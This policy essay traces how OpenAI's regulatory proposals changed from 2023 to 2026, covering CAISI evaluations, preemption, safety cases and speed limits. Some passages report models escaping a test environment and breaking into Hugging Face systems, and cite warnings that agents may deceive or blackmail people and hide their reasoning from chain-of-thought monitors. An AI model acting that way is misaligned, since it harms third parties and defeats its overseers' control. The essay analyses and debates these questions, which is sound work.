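The biggest new duty was a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the federal AI testing body. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo this evaluation before public release. This went further than the White House order issued that week, which made federal reviews voluntary. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and then decide for itself whether to release the model.

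CAISI would also have to meet a deadline set by law. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI wanted to protect iterative deployment and avoid "a single institutional gatekeeper". The worry about delay is reasonable, since an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months. But the deadline would also allow a model to be released before its evaluation was finished.

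Suppose the deadline is 60 days and CAISI has two teams, each of which needs six weeks to evaluate a model. If four developers submit models in the same week, the teams will finish only two in time, and the other two developers can release their models without government testing. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to enforce it. OpenAI asked Congress to give CAISI permanent legal status, proper funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers, all of which would help increase that capacity.

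Khan was more worried that preemption could remove the state laws before the federal system was able to work. A bill can preempt state laws as soon as the president signs it, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and no certified assessors. Definitions also take time, and four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents counted.

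The blueprint's wording leaves unclear whether a framework is "in place" when Congress passes it or when CAISI can evaluate models. Congress could prevent preemption from starting before CAISI is ready by delaying it until CAISI has, for example, completed its first five evaluations.

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that would let the government block or reverse a release. Both companies sell frontier models and stood to lose from a veto, so commercial pressure alone does not explain why OpenAI left one out of its blueprint.

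The blueprint did give CAISI's evaluations some force. Federal agencies would be allowed to use a frontier system only if it had gone through a recognised evaluation. A developer that released a model before evaluation might therefore lose government customers, which matters more to a company with large federal contracts than to one that sells mainly to the public.

### One model under three regimes

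A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between OpenAI's proposals. A developer submits a model to the government on 1 January and wants to release it in early March. The developer's tests suggest that the model might be able to break into well-defended company networks without human help. Government evaluators are busy and do not finish until 1 June, when they conclude that the danger is real.

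Under the licensing system that Altman described in 2023, the model would have to meet government safety standards, and independent experts would check that it did. The agency could refuse the licence, and the developer would have to wait for its decision, even if that took until June. This would prevent the harm, but it would also delay a harmless model by three months, and network defenders would have to do without it in the meantime.

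Under the March 2025 partnership, nobody outside the company would have to test the model. The developer could invite the federal office to look at it, but could still release it in March or even on 2 January. The June finding would only be advice. If California had a law against releasing dangerous models, the developer would be exempt because it belonged to the partnership.

Under the 2026 blueprint, the developer would have to assess the model and CAISI would have to evaluate it. If the law allowed 60 days, CAISI would miss the 2 March deadline and the developer could release the model. If CAISI then finished its evaluation in June, after the model had been in use for three months, it could recommend withdrawal, and the developer would have to publish its response. Withdrawal would achieve very little if the developer had already published the weights.

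| Question | Licence, May 2023 | Partnership, March 2025 | Blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test the model? | The developer and independent experts | Nobody | The developer and CAISI |
| Who can stop its release? | The licensing agency | Only the developer | Only the developer |
| What if the government is slow? | The release waits | The release does not depend on the government | The release goes ahead after the deadline |
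| What would the public learn? | Whether the model met the standards, according to independent audits | Whatever the developer chose to publish | CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
| Could a state block the release? | Altman did not ask for preemption | No, if its law concerned frontier model security | No, if its law concerned the same frontier safety risks |

The blueprint is much closer to the 2023 proposal on testing and publicity, but like the 2025 proposal, it leaves the final decision to the developer. A developer that ignored a published warning would have to answer to reporters, customers and perhaps a jury. That may restrain a company with a reputation to protect, but it is less likely to restrain one that is short of money or convinced that CAISI is wrong.

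Congress could address OpenAI's concern about slow officials without giving up the power to stop a release. It could keep the 60-day deadline and let CAISI extend it once, for 30 days, if early results were alarming.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the request to California

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their environment during an internal test and broken into systems at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, models from Anthropic and Meta had also accessed or tried to access outside systems during tests.

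The blueprint, less than two months old, was poorly designed for such an event. It called for CAISI to evaluate models before public release and for companies to report incidents involving deployed models, but the models at fault were still in testing. OpenAI had also proposed periodic outside assessments of internal deployments and monitoring. These might have revealed a weak test environment, but Hugging Face would not have learned from them that someone else's model was inside its systems.

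In August, OpenAI asked California to fill part of this gap. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". Lehane later explained that a developer would have to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model got past its security controls without permission during development or evaluation. The duty would apply only if the model also materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. A model that escaped onto the internet but failed to get into anyone's network would not trigger it.

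SB 53 already makes developers report critical incidents to the state, so the change would mainly help victims, who need to know quickly which passwords to replace and which files to check. It would have been little burden to OpenAI, since Hugging Face already knew about the July incident. But the rule would be useful whatever OpenAI's motive, especially when a developer would prefer not to disclose an incident.

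The request also fits awkwardly with Lehane's July warning about policy creep, because OpenAI was asking a state to go beyond the common core five weeks after urging states to stick to it. Lehane addressed this in September by writing that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". If so, states need a way to decide which additions are improvements, and OpenAI had offered no criterion other than its own support.

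### The call for mandatory rules

On 9 September, Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. "We cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good," he wrote. He still wanted everything in the blueprint, and he added a duty to monitor models for misalignment and show that the safeguards worked. He also called for shared standards on when developers should slow or stop development, which the blueprint had mostly left for policymakers to consider later.

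Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws. Besides the bill on auditors, it endorsed three others in California. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. SB 1119 would require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children. AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that produce it, screen for dangerous orders. This safeguard would work even if a model misbehaved, because someone with instructions for a pathogen would still need the materials.

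The Next Web argued that the national rules would favour established companies. It said that well-resourced laboratories already did everything on Lehane's list and would comply easily if it became law, while a smaller company would have to set up a whole department. It had also reported that the government's rules for reviewing frontier models were secret and that the companies that had read them were the incumbents.

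Lehane had anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote that the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. He argued that the rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading laboratories currently set their own. He also defended open models, saying that most of them competed on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

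His answer works for small companies, particularly if Congress adopts a threshold like the House draft's $500 million in revenue. It does not address the secret review rules, which would put a new frontier developer at a disadvantage even if it were well funded. Publishing as much of those rules as is safe would reduce that disadvantage.

The Next Web's point that OpenAI already performed the duties it endorsed is also a weaker objection than it sounds. A law would stop OpenAI from abandoning those practices when they became inconvenient, which a voluntary policy cannot do. The endorsement is still little evidence of OpenAI's willingness to make sacrifices, because the company gave up little by making it.

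### The choice of venue

Another criticism is that OpenAI supports state regulation only where it expects to like the result. The Next Web noted that the company had said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including the power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state. Leading the Future, the super PAC network partly funded by Brockman, had pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI's support for state bills and its president's donations could be consistent with each other if the question was "which state rules, not whether".

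Governors were important to the strategy. Lehane told Politico that the final decision rested with them, and that Newsom and Hochul were sensitive to how an overly strict law would affect their states' AI economies. Newsom's spokesperson called any suggestion that one company had engineered his decisions false and a "slap in the face" to the people who had helped write California's laws.

Lehane defended the division between states and the federal government by citing federal expertise, as Kwon had in his letter on SB 1047. But a state could use that expertise by acting on CAISI's findings. For instance, it could ban the sale of a model that CAISI had judged unsafe, without needing classified information of its own.

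Florida's proposal and the blueprint differ on whether an authority can stop a product. OpenAI had accepted state requirements to publish documents and pay auditors, and testing of its models by a federal body, but it had not accepted any state or federal authority that could stop a product. Opposing Florida's proposal would have been consistent with everything OpenAI had asked for since 2025, but its silence does not prove that it opposed the proposal.

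### Altman on pacing

On 12 September, Altman backed a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to "pace the frontier". Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would begin to slow AI development without waiting for Congress. According to Constantin, Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that companies did not need an exemption or a new law to start.

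Altman's main example was the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. He acknowledged that OpenAI's older safety policies had focused on finished models and neglected what happened during development. The company now wrote safety cases before training runs it expected to "significantly increase capability". This practice addressed the weakness the Hugging Face incident had exposed.

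Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continued any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI admitted that its own documents were not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and treated full safety cases as a goal.

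In those industries, however, a regulator reads the safety case and can reject it. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that a similar independent review might at some point be important before developers started to train new systems. A safety case is weaker when the developer both writes and approves it. Its author may miss the same problem twice, and an executive who has already paid for the computers may be reluctant to reject it.

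*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors included time for a developer to fix problems before an assessor published them. Security researchers commonly allow this, because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when the finding is that a developer's management ignored warnings, since it would mostly protect the company from embarrassment. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would prevent a developer from postponing publication indefinitely.

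### The Security Council

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for compatible national and international standards under American leadership, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. Altman presented these ideas to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

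Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. He said companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that the models would stay under human control. He also said the most important decisions could not be made "by labs in San Francisco alone" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

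Taken literally, the first statement would rule out training any frontier model, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The test of a strong case is more workable, and stricter than anything in the June blueprint, under which a developer could finish and release a model whatever CAISI concluded. But Altman asked for standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He did not ask the Council to create a body that could refuse permission, like the one he and his colleagues proposed in 2023.

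The American government rejected even a modest version. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said concerns about controlling AI were no reason "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador warned against splitting the world into rival technology camps and promoted open-source models. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, was more receptive and promised to make AI central to the G20's discussions in 2027. OpenAI's plan depended on American leadership, so Kratsios's refusal was a greater obstacle than China's objections.

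### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The June blueprint had already called for such a mandate in principle, but OpenAI was now supporting one in a bill that Congress could pass. Lehane endorsed the audit requirement but not the whole bill, which left OpenAI free to oppose the rest.

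The administration preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord's title does not refer to the far more powerful systems OpenAI meant by the term in 2023. On 3 December, the White House said OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due on 31 January 2027.

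The auditors will therefore start work before they have those standards. A company can also leave a voluntary accord or hire a lenient auditor. Still, the Accord may make a law easier to pass, because companies that already pay for audits will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

### Speed limits

Just before the midterm elections on 3 November, OpenAI told VandeHei and Allen that it would soon propose mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI systems and lobby Congress more aggressively. Lehane said his team had been collecting policy ideas since August and wanted to present them during the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress in January.

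Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a technical version on 22 November. He proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as Deccan Chronicle reported. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of text prediction:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the text that actually came next

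If a model gave three successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. A better model would have a lower perplexity. Developers might agree not to go below a perplexity of 4 on a particular set of texts until they had met a safety requirement.

Perplexity is easy to measure, and a developer can track it during training, so it is more useful for a speed limit than a test of the finished model. But later training can also make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss that progress, so Pachocki also wanted other measurements.

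On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI systems could exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people's own capabilities grew; developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026; *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would assess how well people could monitor a model.

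OpenAI said that it had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had hurt its competitive position. It argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and that common rules would reduce this problem. This argument is sound and is also the best argument for a law, because a company that gains by breaking a voluntary agreement has a reason to break it.

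The essay called for laboratories to agree on limits, whereas Lehane had spoken four weeks earlier of mandatory safeguards. It gave no figure for the first threshold and did not say what evidence would satisfy the monitoring check. It also did not say who would review that evidence or who could order a developer to pause, roles that Altman had proposed in May 2023 for a licensing agency.

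## Did OpenAI's threat model change?

OpenAI attributes its 2026 proposals to progress in the technology. In September, Lehane wrote that "the recent jump in capabilities" was why the company now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before. If the same explanation covers the whole period since 2023, each new policy should follow a change in what OpenAI believed about the dangers. Its safety publications fit that explanation fairly well for 2026 but badly for March 2025, when OpenAI asked for relief from state laws without mentioning dangers it was describing elsewhere.

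### How iterative deployment began

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It held back the full version because it feared malicious uses, such as mass-produced fake news. At first it published only a version with 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. A version with 355 million came out that spring, along with sample outputs and a basic method for detecting them, according to OpenAI's six-month review. The company released the full model in November.

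*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. But OpenAI could not take back a model's weights once it had published them, so it could limit the harm only by delaying release. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, it ran its most capable models on its own servers, where it could monitor customers and cut them off. This made early release much less risky, and OpenAI began to treat it as a way to discover dangers.

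Altman testified in 2023 that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release. A licensing agency could have examined the model during that time without delaying its release.

### What OpenAI feared in 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, OpenAI wrote that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It thought AGI might arrive soon or in the distant future. It said it would significantly change its plans for "continuous deployment" if deployment began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race.

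In December 2023 OpenAI turned these general worries into an internal rule, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" with safeguards in place, and not to continue developing one that still scored "critical". A model that could do AI research entirely by itself would score "critical", because it might set off an "intelligence explosion" in which each improvement made the next one easier. OpenAI gave no dates for these risks and described its thresholds as speculative.

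Altman had described largely the same dangers to the Senate seven months earlier, including self-replication, biological agents and manipulation. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its test results. The main difference from licensing was that OpenAI's own chief executive would decide whether a model could go ahead, though the board could overrule him.

### From one leap to a series of releases

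By 7 March 2025, six days before Lehane's submission to the White House, OpenAI had published *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI named three kinds of failure: misuse by people, misaligned AI and disruption of society. It wrote that, at worst, they could cause an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might limit the model to trusted users or release only the technologies the model had invented.

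If AGI comes in one leap, experience with weaker systems gives little warning, and the last chance to prevent a disaster is before the leap. An agency that can refuse permission is then justified even if it causes long delays. If progress comes in small steps, developers learn from each release how to make the next one safer, and they can probably correct a mistake before it becomes a catastrophe. Delaying releases would also delay this learning. It is also harder to decide at which step a licence should become compulsory.

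But small improvements in a model can cause a large change in the harm it can do. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed:

chance of a successful attack = (chance of success at each step)¹⁰

A model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step attack 70 per cent of the time will complete about 3 attacks in 100. At 80 per cent it will complete about 11, at 90 per cent about 35, and at 95 per cent about 60. A developer who had watched models at the first two rates fail nearly every time might be badly surprised by models at the next two.

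Continuous progress can also be fast. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI, noted that OpenAI expected the world to change more than it had since the 1500s. Predicting such a change would not make it safe. Robert Trager of Oxford's AI governance initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, which OpenAI might not be able to do.

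In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment only if developers also used it to "figure out when to stop". A licence could serve that purpose. OpenAI already practised iterative deployment when Altman asked for licences in May 2023, so the company evidently thought then that licensing was compatible with it. The continuous view makes licensing less valuable but does not explain why OpenAI abandoned the proposal.

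### Brundage's criticism

OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its old thinking. The company suggested it had been very cautious with a weak model because it expected AGI to come suddenly.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on a belief in sudden AGI. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he thought "foreshadowed" iterative deployment. He also worried about the burden of proof, because he thought OpenAI was implying that caution required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and that without such evidence the company should "just keep shipping".

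The 2019 timeline supports Brundage's account. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and gave researchers material for studying detection. Some of its staff may have expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but the release plan makes just as much sense without that belief.

His point about the burden of proof matters here because licensing requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough to release. If critics must prove that it is dangerous, the developer can release it whenever the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for a new model.

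OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it did edit the passage. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI called its caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. It now calls the caution "outsized" and writes that it "initially" did not release GPT-2. OpenAI may have made the edit in response to Brundage, and it now at least acknowledges that it released the model later. It still attributes its caution to the belief in a sudden leap.

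### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI published a new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April, a month after asking the White House for preemption. The framework dropped some of the dangers Altman had stressed in 2023 and gave more attention to another.

| Category in 2023 | What a "critical" model might do | Status after April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help | Kept |
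| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat | Biological and chemical kept; radiological and nuclear moved to research |
| Persuasion | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Removed |
| Autonomy | Copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, or do AI research alone | Self-improvement kept; self-replication moved to research |

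OpenAI would study the dangers in the research categories but would not set thresholds that could stop a model. It thought the threat model for self-replication was not mature enough for stricter treatment, though Altman had used self-replication as his example of a licensing test in 2023. Fifteen months after the revision, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

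Fortune put the removal of persuasion in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which now required thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would address political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of abuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He had asked o3, an OpenAI model, to evaluate the argument, and its response recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

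OpenAI would now release a "high" model once safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model became "critical", OpenAI would halt its development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet worked out what those were. One sign that a model was critical for self-improvement would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that pace, a new generation of models would take about four weeks instead of twenty, so a six-month licence review would last longer than six generations.

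The revision also weakened OpenAI's commitment to outside checks. In 2023, OpenAI promised that independent experts would audit its evaluations. Now it would arrange outside testing if it decided that a release warranted testing and suitable testers were available. Another new clause allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI could do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and remain more cautious than the rival. Common legal standards would make such a clause largely unnecessary, at least for rivals subject to those standards.

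OpenAI had therefore become less worried about persuasion, or at least considered it a lesser kind of danger. But it also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could do new science, and that models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

### Two schools of thought

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI described two ways of thinking about AI. It might resemble earlier technologies, such as the printing press and the internet, and spread slowly enough for society and ordinary policy to adapt. Or superintelligence might arrive and spread at a speed humanity had never seen.

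OpenAI placed the AI of the day roughly in the first group, so it argued that most developers, and nearly all uses of existing models, should face few new rules and no "50-state patchwork". It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028. It called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and said governments should work together on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It also said the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down as AI came closer to recursive self-improvement.

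OpenAI wrote that "typical regulation" probably could not do much about superintelligence either, and that companies would need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments. New laws therefore had little role in either case, since existing policy tools would mostly suffice if AI was normal and regulation would not keep up if it was extraordinary. In 2023, OpenAI had instead asked for compulsory inspections and limits on deployment for superintelligence. Its proposed remedy had changed, but it still considered the danger catastrophic.

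OpenAI may have been right that an agency would be too slow, but a law can authorise officials to act quickly in an emergency. Unless officials have that authority, working with the executive branch will not stop an unwilling developer.

### Pachocki's essay

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026), who had become OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024 after Sutskever left, published *An Alien Mind*, the company's most alarming account of AI risk since 2023. Based on internal results, he strongly expected that AI could keep improving at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He thought the next few years would probably bring further jumps at least as large as those since 2023.

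Pachocki wrote that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that some AI agents would pursue their own objectives and might bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He also warned of engineered pathogens and of a few people gaining extreme power by directing work that once required thousands of experts.

His most specific concern was monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish these steps during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in them, and researchers can read them for signs of misalignment. Pachocki gave three reasons why this was becoming less reliable:

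- models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise;
- they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning;
- they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

This is a serious problem for OpenAI's March 2025 argument, because developers can learn from each release only if they can tell what the model did and why. If monitoring gets worse as models improve, developers will learn less from each release while mistakes become more dangerous, even if progress remains smooth.

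Pachocki wanted scaling to continue only as far as confidence in safety allowed. He called for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until those bars existed. He thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI.

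Pachocki also recalls in the essay that in mid-2023, he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models. They spent that night at the office, thinking about machines meaningfully smarter than people and wondering how to alert others. If his memory is right, one of OpenAI's senior researchers was already worried a year before the company opposed SB 1047.

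### The continuity reading

The strongest defence of OpenAI's record is that it has consistently argued for strict rules once AI becomes dangerous enough and for leaving weaker systems alone. In 2023 both OpenAI's essay on superintelligence and Altman's answers in the Senate exempted existing models. OpenAI could therefore ask for licences then and oppose burdens on its products two years later without contradicting itself.

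On this reading, the danger emerged only in 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By the summer of 2026, its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and AI was doing part of the research needed to build its successors. OpenAI then asked for mandatory rules, as its principle required.

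There was also a good reason not to regulate early. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release and later co-founded Anthropic, reflected on it in a 2024 passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. He warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policies, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. If he is right, a company that expected danger in 2026 could sensibly have opposed strict laws in 2024.

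This reading explains OpenAI's timing better than any theory that the company simply favours or opposes regulation. It explains less well how the dangers OpenAI described relate to the policies it sought at the time.

| Date | OpenAI's view of the danger | Policy it sought |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2023 | Existential risk, possibly within ten years | A licence and an international inspectorate |
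| December 2023 to August 2024 | Critical models too dangerous to develop without safeguards | Federal policy instead of SB 1047 |
| March to April 2025 | Transformation within a few years; severe risks soon | Voluntary testing and preemption |
| November 2025 | Potential catastrophe; a slowdown might be needed near self-improvement | Few new rules for current AI |
| June to September 2026 | Further large jumps within a few years; monitoring getting worse | Mandatory evaluation, with no government veto |

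### Where the continuity reading fails

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to explain as a concern about regulating weaker systems, because in his letter Kwon objected mainly to the state as regulator, not to the bill's threshold for which systems it covered. He also did not object to the level of harm, although SB 1047 covered damage of $500 million and OpenAI's own framework was concerned with hundreds of billions.

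OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is harder still to explain. In February, OpenAI (2025) had reported to the Paris AI summit that it would continue developing only models that scored "high" or below. It also discussed misalignment and human control in its safety essay and its April framework. The submission came between these publications and contained none of this. A change in OpenAI's view of the dangers can't explain the omission.

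Different departments probably wrote the documents, and the framework covered what OpenAI would do, not what governments should require. But the principle of sparing weaker systems implied that the submission should also have proposed binding rules that would begin once a model became dangerous. OpenAI already had thresholds that could have triggered those rules. Asking for mandatory testing of any "critical" model would not have burdened OpenAI that year, because it had no such model.

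Instead, Lehane asked for preemption with no date or capability level at which it would end. Clark's warning applies to that request too, because the states could regain their powers only if Congress acted again or a court intervened. The timing was also poor, because a new agency takes years to build. If OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, 2025 was the time to start building one.

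OpenAI's view of the dangers did change in 2026, and mandatory rules followed, but the form of those rules is still unexplained. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an authority that could restrict dangerous models. When it later judged that such models were close or had arrived, it asked for an evaluator that could not stop a release. Pachocki's mandated safety bars come closer to the 2023 position, because an agency enforcing them would need the power to stop a developer. He did not say which body should have that power, and OpenAI has not included it in a legislative proposal.

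### The departures from the safety teams

A company's actions are useful evidence of its threat model because publishing a warning takes little effort. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, and acknowledged that existing alignment methods would not work for superintelligence.

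The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan reported that about six people familiar with the team told Fortune it never received the promised computing power. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo said nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left.

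Brundage, who had led a team studying how OpenAI and the world should prepare for AGI, left in October. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the limits on what he could publish were increasingly restrictive. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and thought the company's leaders would not dispute this.

If Brundage was right, OpenAI's leaders still believed in the danger but had given other things priority. The departures may still have changed the company's outlook without anybody changing their mind, because the people who worried most were more likely to leave. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 three months after the Superalignment team broke up. That timing is consistent with the safety staff losing influence, though people who resign in protest are not neutral witnesses and the company's published framework remained in force.

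OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra. On the same day as the essay, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. But Pachocki considered Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, and he had written only that laboratories could not responsibly continue at full speed "for much longer". By the end of November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, weakening its competitive position. That sacrifice makes the pause much better evidence of fear than the essay.

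### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

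According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

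Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company has legitimate secrets, including security details that would help a thief. Outsiders who haven't seen the messages and the policies can't judge whether the dismissal was justified.

The dispute is weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thinks its models are. It matters more for the system of outside assessment that the company had spent the summer recommending. Assessors rely on employees to explain how a developer trained a model and where its tests are weak. Employees will be reluctant to do this if they could lose their jobs over a misjudged message. A federal law on independent assessment could reduce that risk by specifying what employees may tell an assessor without their employer's permission.

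## Did OpenAI's commercial and political position change?

By March 2025, when OpenAI asked for preemption without federal rules, the company had grown much larger, a new president had taken office, and five of the nine people credited in its 2023 essay on superintelligence had left. OpenAI's view of the dangers does not explain the request, but any of these changes could have altered its policy. The order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

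### A bigger business with more rivals

OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) gives the fairest comparison across these years. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported $1.6 billion near the end of 2023 in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*. It had reached only $1.3 billion by October, so it must have been lower when Altman testified that May. LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* gives the chief financial officer's figures of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. By November 2026 it was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

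| Measure | 2023 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $1.6 billion in December | About $6 billion | About $50 billion |
| Valuation | About $29 billion | $157 billion, rising to $300 billion on 31 March | $1.25 trillion |
| Weekly users | 100 million in November | 400 million | 1.2 billion |
| Computing plans | Capacity from Microsoft | $500 billion over four years, shared with partners | About $600 billion of spending through 2030 |
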